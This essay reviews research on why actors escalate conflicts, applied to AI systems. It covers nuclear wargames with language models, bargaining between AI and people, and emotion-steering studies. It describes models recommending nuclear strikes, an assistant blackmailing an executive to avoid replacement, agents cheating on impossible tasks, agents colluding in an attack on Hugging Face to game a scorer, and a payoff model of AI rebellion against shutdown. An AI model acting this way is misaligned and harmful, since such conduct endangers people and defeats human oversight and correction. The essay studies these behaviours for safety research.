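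The closest thing to a fair comparison is a brief remark about the first-strike scenario. In early rounds without an enforced deadline, GPT-5.2 de-escalated even though Payne had told it that survival depended on striking first. With the deadline enforced, its highest moves in that scenario were 950 and 1,000. This suggests that the deadline mattered, but a matched set of games would be much stronger evidence.

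Accidents also inflated the numbers. GPT-5.2 never chose full nuclear war, but random accidents raised its choices of 950 in one game and 725 in another to 1,000. Using the moves it actually chose in those two games lowers its median with a deadline from 900 to about 790, still far above 175.

GPT-5.2's behaviour may also have been a reasonable way to play. In one scenario, the side with more territory after turn 15 won a mining concession and the other got nothing. GPT-5.2 was behind on turn 15, wrote that there was "no future turn to recover", and used a tactical nuclear weapon, which won it the game. Like the trailing competitor with 7 points and one move left, it had a reason to gamble that didn't depend on decline or resentment.

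### Preventive reasoning that may have come from the prompt

Two scenarios described one state as a rising challenger and the other as a declining hegemon. Payne reports that in all of these games, models reasoned about acting before the balance of power shifted, and he counts this as support for power transition theory.

At most six of the nine games without a deadline were of this kind, since at least three were about alliances instead. Claude Sonnet 4 played in all six except possibly one, so the result may reflect that model more than language models in general.

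A more serious problem is that Claude cited a statement that doesn't appear in the scenario prompts in Payne's appendix. Playing the rising power, it wrote that "the scenario explicitly states this opportunity may not come again", and later in the same game it called this an instruction. Either Claude made it up, or Payne gave the models an instruction that isn't in the appendix. He might have included it when he told one side that it was the aggressor.

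Some second-hand evidence suggests that the appendix is incomplete. In *Shall we play a game?*, nick238's Hacker News discussion, a commenter quotes a line, reportedly from Payne's code, that describes nuclear options as potentially "important strategic tools when vital interests are at stake". That line isn't in the printed scenarios either. The code is public, so checking each game's full instructions should settle the question.

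If Payne did tell the models that the opportunity might not return, it is not surprising that they mentioned it. The models did repeat his wording elsewhere. His first-strike prompt warned that the "window for preemptive action is closing rapidly", and Gemini used almost the same words to justify launching a full nuclear war.

Claude's remark about the opportunity also came from the rising side, whereas in Fearon's model the declining state attacks early. Payne does give an example from the declining side, in which Claude wrote that it had "limited time before my position deteriorates further". However, he had already told that side that it was in decline and that appearing weak would speed its decline. His published rules do not make the rising state stronger each turn, so the decline existed only in the description.

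A better experiment would randomly assign models a description of the same state as rising, steady or declining, and give them no advice about what to do. It would then compare their moves rather than their wording, because models can use the language of preventive war without being any more likely to start one.

### Why no model made a concession

The eight options below zero each involved a concession, and no model chose one, even when it was losing badly. The mildest move any model made was a return to pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 45 of roughly 650 choices. Payne finds this puzzling and somewhat alarming. He suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to capitulate, or that models may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

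The rules are a simpler explanation. A model that conceded would usually lose territory, and it would get nothing in return because the two sides had no way to negotiate a settlement. Payne had also told the models that backing down would lose them allies or encourage challengers around the world. A model's refusal to concede under these conditions is weak evidence of whether it would accept a fair compromise.

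Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, think the training text matters too. The classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about ending a nuclear crisis or accepting defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while their private doubts mostly stay out of the training data. This seems plausible, but people outside the companies that train the models can't easily check it.

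It would help to know how people play Payne's game. Payne cites an earlier wargame about a crisis between the United States and China, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts. That game had no nuclear options, so it can't show whether experts would have made concessions in Payne's game.

### Accidents and a memory for betrayal

Every nuclear-level move in Payne's simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more extreme. There were 46 of these accidents in the 21 games, and only the side that had the accident knew about it. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that the accidents could only escalate the conflict, and that Payne counted them among the models' actions.

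The accidents make it harder to compare the models. Payne contrasts GPT-5.2 with Claude, which never went beyond 850. But an accident of two or three steps would have taken Claude from 850 to full nuclear war too. If Claude chose 850 ten times, with a 10% chance of an accident each time and one, two or three steps equally likely, it had about an even chance of avoiding such an accident. Claude may therefore have avoided full nuclear war partly by luck.

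The simulation's memory rules also affect what one can conclude about grudges. Models normally saw only the opponent's last five turns. But if an opponent had made a nuclear-level move far beyond what it had announced, Payne kept that betrayal in view for longer and reduced its weight by about 15% each turn, which left about 20% after ten turns. Payne based this on research into human memory, which is reasonable for simulating people. But it means a model that still distrusts its opponent ten turns later may only be responding to a reminder.

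Even with these reminders, models didn't reliably learn from being deceived. In 70% of its moves between 200 and 500, Claude went further than it had announced, and Payne reports that its opponents failed to adapt. Running the same games with and without the record of betrayals could show whether models act as if they hold grudges when they aren't reminded.

### Losing, level and winning

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, comes closer to testing the effect of a weak position. Each of nine models advised a fictional country, Alpha, in the last round of a contest over a resource. Alpha had nuclear weapons ready to launch and its rival had none, so a strike would win the game without any risk of retaliation. Touchent wrote the first nine rounds in advance and varied how much of the resource each side held in the last one. He ran each version 30 times per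 model. The table gives how often five of the models recommended a launch when he asked in English:

| Model | Alpha losing (10% to 55%) | Level (30% each) | Alpha winning (55% to 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Opus, Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro launched less often when Alpha was winning. Gemini 3 Flash's launch rate also fell, though less clearly, from 93% to 79%. Haiku didn't fit this pattern. The models from OpenAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek launched almost every time, so Alpha's position could make little difference.

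Losing has a very large effect on Opus, but this isn't necessarily an effect of decline, since a country with 10% of the resource could have had 5% the round before. Touchent also told the models that their leaders expected them to win, and when Alpha was losing, a nuclear strike was the only way to win. The most natural reading is that Opus would launch to follow its instructions, but not when it had at least some chance of winning without a strike.

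GPT-5.2 played cautiously in Payne's games without a deadline, but in Touchent's experiment it recommended a strike every time in English, even when Alpha had practically won. Touchent had removed the risk of retaliation, set the decision in the final round and presented it as a move in a board game. Any of these choices could explain the difference, so it seems unwise to call a model "restrained" or "aggressive" on the basis of one simulation.

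### Losses described in words

In a separate study, *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (2025), Payne tested whether prospect theory applies to language models. He found that it often predicted the models' choices, and that describing an outcome as a loss rather than a gain changed those choices much more in military scenarios than in civilian ones.

This result is relevant to the claim about decline because a model advising a government could become more willing to gamble if officials described the situation as a loss. The wording also sets the reference point in advance, which is rarely possible in historical studies.

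The models were probably trained on many descriptions of prospect theory and its standard examples, and may have reproduced a pattern they learned there, in which people gamble to avoid losses. New scenarios make simple memorization less likely, though a model given a military story could still draw on others in which commanders take desperate risks. The source of the pattern may not matter much to someone relying on a model's advice, since the advice would be risky either way. It matters more for predicting what a model will do when nobody has described its situation as a loss.

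### Retaliation and forgiveness

Repeated games can show how models respond to being cheated. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In one version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models* (Akata et al., 2023) found that GPT-4, now several generations old, was particularly unforgiving and defected in every round after its opponent had defected once.

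That looks like a grudge, but it can also earn more points. A player that keeps defecting gets 5 points a round instead of 3 if the opponent goes back to cooperating, but both get only 1 if the opponent retaliates. GPT-4 might have been protecting itself, exploiting a generous opponent or copying a well-known strategy. Akata and colleagues could also change its behaviour by giving it more information about the other player, which suggests that the response wasn't fixed.

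Later models differed from one another. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports tournaments of the same game that produced nearly 32,000 decisions. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and punished those who defected. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this badly hurt their results, while Anthropic's Claude was the most willing to return to cooperation after an opponent had exploited it. Payne sees strong similarities between these results and his crisis games, but Claude fits poorly because it was the most forgiving player in the tournaments and yet escalated relentlessly in the crisis games without a deadline.

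None of these games isolates resentment. A researcher could let models give up some of their own points in the final round to take points from their opponent, and check whether they treated opponents that had cheated differently from those that had always cooperated.

### Asking the same question again

Payne played most combinations of models and scenario only once. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gives good reason to doubt that one run is enough. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about whether to escalate a crisis. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country that the model advised and adding sentences to some versions. They gave each prompt to eight models five times, with the answer options in random order. A model's five answers all agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts.

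The share of responses that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8% (Baidu's ERNIE 4.5) to 23% (Zhipu's GLM-4.7), and nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended actual nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of responses, but it also recommended no escalation most often, in 58%. These rates are not directly comparable with the much higher figure of 95% of games in Payne's study, because they are shares of single answers and the models lost no territory by choosing peace.

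The benchmark includes a partial test of desperation. In some versions, Jensen and colleagues added a sentence saying that the country's survival was in danger, and this raised the rate of nuclear threats and use for three of the eight models. But they always paired it with a sentence that mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response, so the increase could be a reaction to the danger or to the suggestion.

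Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when they were advising North Korea. They may have been imitating descriptions of its government in their training data. If so, a model could act as though a state were resentful or desperate because of the state's reputation, even if nothing in the scenario suggested it.

GPT-5.2 appears in this benchmark and in Touchent's and Payne's studies. Newer models have since replaced it and many of the others tested. These newer models may also be sensitive to wording, but they probably won't show the same rates.

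### Making escalation less likely

The same sensitivity can make escalation fairly easy to reduce, at least in a simulation. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, made two simple, non-technical changes to an earlier wargame and found substantially less escalation throughout. They conclude that calls to restrict the use of language models in national security are premature. This conclusion seems too strong, because a safeguard that works in one game may fail in another, and officials who want more aggressive advice could remove it.

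Touchent reduced escalation by switching the language from English to Japanese. When Alpha and its rival were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. When Alpha was winning, it did so in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese. Other models that launched almost every time in English did so in Japanese too.

The language in which the model reasoned mattered more than the language of the question. In a further test with Alpha winning, Touchent told Sonnet which language to reason in:

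| Language of the question | Launches when reasoning in English | Launches when reasoning in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English | 93% | 37% |
| Japanese | 80% | 7% |

Sonnet often mentioned civilian deaths or moral costs when it reasoned in Japanese, although Touchent's prompt had left them out. Such language was associated with fewer launches in English too. With Alpha winning, Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 English runs with moral vocabulary and 11 of the 17 without it. Touchent chose the list of moral words after reading the answers, so this link needs checking on new data. A seemingly harmless instruction to write out its analysis in English raised Sonnet's launch rate from 40% to 93%.

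Training may also reduce escalation. In an earlier wargame with five models, summarized in a policy brief by Stanford University's HAI institute, the most escalatory model was the only one not trained on human feedback. One model is too few to show that the lack of this training was the reason. Payne suspects that similar training made GPT-5.2 cautious until a deadline made defeat look certain, but he can't check this without access to OpenAI's training data.

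Developers would need to know whether any of these methods still work when a model is losing. In Touchent's study, that depended on the model. When Alpha was losing, switching to Japanese cut Claude Opus 4.6's launch rate from 90% to 43%, but Sonnet's only from 97% to 90%. Someone who tested Sonnet only in level or winning positions would have greatly overestimated how well the switch worked.

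## Which explanations hold for AI systems as actors

Some causes of escalation require only a goal and a forecast, while others depend on feelings, a body or a long memory, which AI systems may lack. A model might escalate in a simulated crisis for either kind of reason, and the reason affects what would make it stop.

### Bargaining between people and AI

The commitment problem needs two actors with conflicting goals, enough foresight to compare the present with the future, and a coming shift in power. It needs no emotion, so an AI system could face it as easily as a government. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), applies Fearon's and Powell's models to AI systems that have goals in conflict with people's, can reason strategically, and are about as powerful as people. He expects bargaining to be unusually difficult for three reasons:

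- Neither side could easily judge who would win. There has never been such a war, and a test score doesn't translate into a chance of victory. People who think of AI as a docile tool may also assume that they can't lose.
- AI could gain power quickly and in jumps, so people couldn't trust it to keep today's bargain. Some bargains would themselves shift power. A system that accepted an off-switch would become weaker, and one that won the right to improve itself would become stronger.
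- Human enemies often limit their wars by sparing cities and civilians or by respecting a border. AI systems may have none of these, which leaves the two sides with few obvious places to stop.

In Goldstein's main case, people are the declining side. They therefore have a preventive motive to shut AI down early, and an AI system that expects this has a reason to act first. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a similar game, in which people either trust an AI system or try to disable it. Conflict is the only stable outcome if the system has an incentive to seize control. Without that incentive, peace can last, although mutual fear can still lead to a fight.

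An AI system could also be the declining side if its developer planned to replace it. Suppose it will get nothing after this year unless it rebels. Rebelling reduces its payoff by 0.1 but, if it succeeds, wins a prize worth 1 in each of two years. If the chance of success is $p$, rebellion is worth $2p - 0.1$. If people offered the system the whole prize this year, it would rebel only if $p$ were above 55%. If they offered it nothing, it would rebel if $p$ were above 5%. A weak system whose goals conflict with people's could therefore rebel even with little chance of success if cooperating gets it nothing.

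Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving advanced AI systems basic private-law rights so that the systems would have something to gain from peaceful trade, but they admit that this is "not a panacea". In the example, a credible offer raises the threshold for rebellion, but a system very likely to win would still rebel.

### Stable goals and believable promises

These models apply only to AI systems within a certain range of power. Goldstein says they don't describe a system so strong that it would lose almost nothing by fighting people. A commenter on *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, a forum post introducing his paper, compares bargaining with such a system to negotiating with a hurricane. *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?* questions the premise that a powerful AI system would be likely to use its power against people at all.

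Present systems may not have goals stable enough for the argument either. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games and found coherent strategic tendencies that differed by developer. But *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found that changing the language of the prompt altered models' strategies more than changing the model did. A tendency to cooperate in games is much weaker than a goal that a system would protect for months. Present systems seem to have goals that last for a task, which could cause trouble during a long task but probably not a war over the distant future.

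AI systems might eventually make commitments that people can't. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes commitments that penalize breaking a promise from those that remove the option of breaking it. If people could inspect a program and confirm that it would never attack, they would have less reason to disable it before it grew stronger. That would help with Goldstein's main case, where the rising side needs to make a believable promise. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* starts from open-source game theory, which studies players that can read each other's programs.

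People can't yet tell what a neural network will do by reading its code, and a developer can retrain a model after it has made a promise. Commitments can also be threats, and two systems that had irrevocably committed to incompatible demands would have to fight.

Models' statements are poor evidence of commitment. Payne found explicit reasoning about commitment in 62% to 85% of his crisis games, depending on the model, yet the models often did not do what they had announced. *From Apology to Action* (2026) notes that a model may apologize to "repair trust" and then defect.

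### Breaking rules to pass a test

A competitor that can't win safely has reason to gamble if only first place counts. An AI system can have the same incentive when a task is pass or fail. If no honest attempt can pass, any cheating attempt that might succeed looks better than an honest one, unless the system cares about the rules or expects a penalty.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, resembles this situation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had tasks that unintended faults in the test had made impossible. METR concludes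 that the attack was mainly an attempt to understand how the automated scorer worked. The agents believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, but METR understands that OpenAI had not set up such a check.

No rival was gaining on the agents, and Hugging Face had done nothing to them. Serious unauthorized action therefore does not require evident decline or a grudge. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, so the agents were not acting only for themselves. The group's common objective is enough to explain this without any loyalty or shared anger.

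Training models to keep trying may have contributed to the attack, along with the impossible tasks, since one of the models involved was an internal one that OpenAI called "highly-persistent". Comparing how often agents running the same model joined the attack when given solvable or impossible tasks would help separate these causes. Individual agents also behaved differently. In a forum discussion of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a commenter quotes a case in which an agent judged the activity malicious and decided not to participate.

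METR's account of motive is reasonable but uncertain. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, far too many to read closely, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They also relied heavily on the written reasoning of the agents they were studying, which may omit some causes of those agents' behavior.

Scarcity can also make some models aggressive. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), two simulated agents were running out of energy and could attack each other or share. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, but in only 16.7% when the prompt described the situation as a game. The five other models never attacked. Those percentages match 5/6 and 1/6, so the samples may have been tiny. The agents were also short of energy in absolute terms, which isn't the same as losing ground to a rival.

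### Copying human attitudes to loss

People may weigh losses heavily, seek status or want revenge because of how humans evolved and live together. A language model has no such history, but it has learned from text written by people, so it might reproduce the behaviour without the feelings behind it.

The evidence on losses is mixed. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models to rate how gains and losses of up to £12 would feel, then to choose between gambles and sure amounts. When models rated each outcome separately, they usually rated gains more intensely than equal losses. In their choices, losses counted between 0.88 and 1.59 times as much as gains, compared with about twice as much in people. The ratings did not reliably explain the models' choices better than the amounts of money did. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) similarly found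 little loss aversion in the reasoning versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.

A model whose weight on losses is near 1 may still be unsafe when it is losing, because in prospect theory that weight isn't what makes people gamble to avoid a sure loss. But most of Marks and Vollberg's models chose a sure amount over a gamble with the same average value. They showed little sign of a general appetite for risk, although those trials included gains as well as losses.

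Models can also pick up an attitude to loss from what they have just read. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) gave GPT-4o and an older Qwen model the abstracts of three research papers that reported strong, moderate or very weak loss aversion in people. The stronger the effect in the abstract, the more loss-averse the model became, even though loss aversion was described as a bias. A model that reads a history of desperate gambles before giving advice might become more willing to gamble, even without any fear of losing.

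Status-seeking has less support. An agent that tries to get a passing score from an automated program isn't necessarily seeking status among its peers. Better evidence would be a system that gave up some success at its task to gain recognition with no other use.

### What happens when researchers change an emotion

Researchers can now look for something like emotion inside a model. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 at Anthropic, its developer. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "desperate" and "calm". They recorded its internal activity as long lists of numbers and averaged these for each emotion. They then subtracted the average across all the emotions to get a pattern for each one. They could strengthen or weaken a pattern while the model worked,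 which they call steering.

In one test, the model played an office assistant that learned from company emails that another AI system would soon replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern raised the rate to 72%, and strengthening the "calm" pattern lowered it to 0%. The researchers used an early version of the model because the final one recognized the test too often to blackmail anyone.

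Sofroniew and colleagues also gave the model impossible coding tasks, a situation much like that of many Hugging Face agents. When they strengthened desperation instead of suppressing it, cheating rose from about 5% to about 70%. In one example where steering led the model to cheat, its written reasoning showed no clear sign of desperation. An agent's calm reasoning is therefore weak evidence that nothing like desperation affected its decision.

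Altering these representations clearly changes conduct. But the threat of replacement was the same with and without steering, so the blackmail results show an effect of desperation and don't test the effect of decline. To test that, researchers would have to vary whether the assistant expected to lose its position and see whether its "desperate" pattern and its conduct changed together.

The results for anger come closest to revenge. A little steering toward anger increased blackmail, but a lot reduced it, partly because the model exposed the affair to the whole company instead. That harmed a particular person and gave up the model's leverage. This shows that a model can act out revenge when researchers strengthen its anger, but not that an injury would make it angry enough to do so without steering.

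Work on other models gives less consistent results. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) found that strengthening a pattern for altruism made a model share more money, but strongly suppressing the pattern could also increase the model's offers. *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026) found that emotion had partly human-like effects, which varied between models and tasks and were sometimes reversed. In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026), anger changed how widely some models searched at first, but didn't reliably make their later decisions worse.

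Whether such patterns amount to emotions is a separate question. Sofroniew and colleagues call them "functional emotions" and do not claim that Claude feels anything. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, think even that term goes too far. Fear in a person narrows attention, speeds up decisions and changes motivation for a while, and they see no comparable set of changes in Claude. They would accept that a language model had emotions if it showed sustained changes of this kind, even without a body.

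In To and colleagues' card game, students' heart rates rose when they faced a rival. A language model has no body, so physical arousal cannot explain any extra risks it takes against a rival. The cause must lie in its training, its instructions or its internal representations.

### What an AI system would need to hold a grudge

Resentment requires a lasting memory of a particular rival, a judgement that the rival was to blame, and a wish to harm it even when doing so no longer brings any practical benefit. The patterns that Sofroniew and colleagues found mostly track the emotion relevant to the current text. They don't persistently record how the assistant feels, although the model can look back at earlier parts of a conversation. Anthropic's later training made the "spiteful" pattern less active and the "brooding" pattern more active.

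A system that starts afresh in every conversation can't remember what a rival did to it last week, though it may have learned about the rival in training or hear about it from its user. *LUDOBENCH* (2026) tested whether models playing the board game Ludo would change their moves when told that an opponent had recently captured one of their pieces, with the board left the same. Qwen-Plus changed 33% of its moves and DeepSeek-Chat 20%, while four other models changed between 0% and 6%. These figures count every changed move, so they show that being told about a past capture can affect play, but not that the models retaliated.

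Systems that keep records are better candidates. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play cooperation games with each other for up to 500 rounds, and varied how many past rounds the copies could see. Seeing more past rounds reduced cooperation in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. For example, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma when it could see two rounds, but 20.6% when it could see 80.

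Liu and colleagues' evidence suggests that the long-memory players they call "grudge-holders" have something milder than a grudge. With longer histories, the models' reasoning contained much less language about trust and cooperation, while language about betrayal and risk stayed about as common. In one of the games, cooperation recovered substantially when the researchers replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds with invented records of cooperation, so an operator could remove this kind of "grudge" by editing a file. Refusing to cooperate with a player that often defects is also sensible caution, as is cooperating less with players of bad reputation, which models do in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026).

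Stored notes can affect an agent's behavior in situations the notes don't cover. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) found that agents whose users had asked them to skip confirmation on minor coding chores later skipped it on simulated high-stakes tasks. A note about one dishonest company might similarly make an agent suspicious of every company. That could be dangerous, but it would be less like resentment, which has a particular target.

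When a rival cheats one of many copies of a model, it is unclear who has been injured. The other copies won't know about it if nobody records it. If the cheated copy writes it in a shared log, thousands of others may read about it within minutes, much faster than a country can teach its children about a lost war. The Hugging Face agents showed that large groups of agents can share information and act on it together. But a copy that reads about another's injury may not treat it as its own. Researchers could test this by giving some copies a record of their own injury and others a record of a different copy's.

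### Advising people who hold a grudge

An AI system that advises or works for resentful people can make a conflict worse without any resentment of its own. A leader who describes a rival's troop withdrawal as a trick might want an adviser to agree, and a model may be too agreeable to object. Sofroniew and colleagues found that strengthening the "loving" pattern made Claude more likely to endorse users' mistaken beliefs, while weakening it made the model less flattering but harsher. They didn't test disputes between rivals, and the unsteered model was rarely extremely flattering.

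The risk of escalation could be greater when an AI system carries out a leader's decision, because an obedient system may not object as a general or finance director would. But a system that asked what an attack was for and presented the rival's side could be more restrained than officials who share the leader's anger. Testers could give a model accounts of the same dispute from an angry official, the rival and a neutral observer, and compare its advice.

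The last row of the table concerns AI as an adviser, and the others concern AI acting for itself.

| Mechanism | What it requires | Do present AI systems meet this? | Evidence | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment problem | Conflicting goals, foresight and a coming shift in power | Partly; their goals seem short-lived and they control few resources | Mainly theory, from Goldstein; strategies in games vary with the prompt | Goals that last across tasks would strengthen the case; promises that others could verify would weaken it |
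| Gambling when behind | An all-or-nothing objective | Yes, in some tasks | METR's report; GPT-5.2's behaviour near deadlines | Finding that agents with impossible tasks break rules no more often than others |
| Weighing losses heavily | Judging outcomes from a reference point | Weakly and inconsistently | Marks and Vollberg; Yechiam and Tarabeih | Strong loss aversion across models without wording that suggests it |
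| Status-seeking | Caring how others rank it | No good evidence | Little direct testing | Systems giving up success at a task for recognition alone |
| Desperation or anger | Internal states that push it toward drastic action | Partly; it needn't feel anything | Steering experiments by Sofroniew and colleagues | Finding that real setbacks produce, or fail to produce, similar effects without steering |
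| Bodily arousal | A body that reacts to a rival | No | Known only from people | A system with bodily reactions that affected its choices |
| Resentment | Memory of a particular rival, blame and a wish to harm it | Some have the memory; the rest is unproven | Liu and colleagues; *LUDOBENCH* | Systems paying to harm one past offender when this brings no other benefit |
| Advising a resentful person | A person with a grudge and an adviser that goes along with it | Plausibly | Indirect, from tests of flattery | Advice that stays the same whoever describes the dispute |
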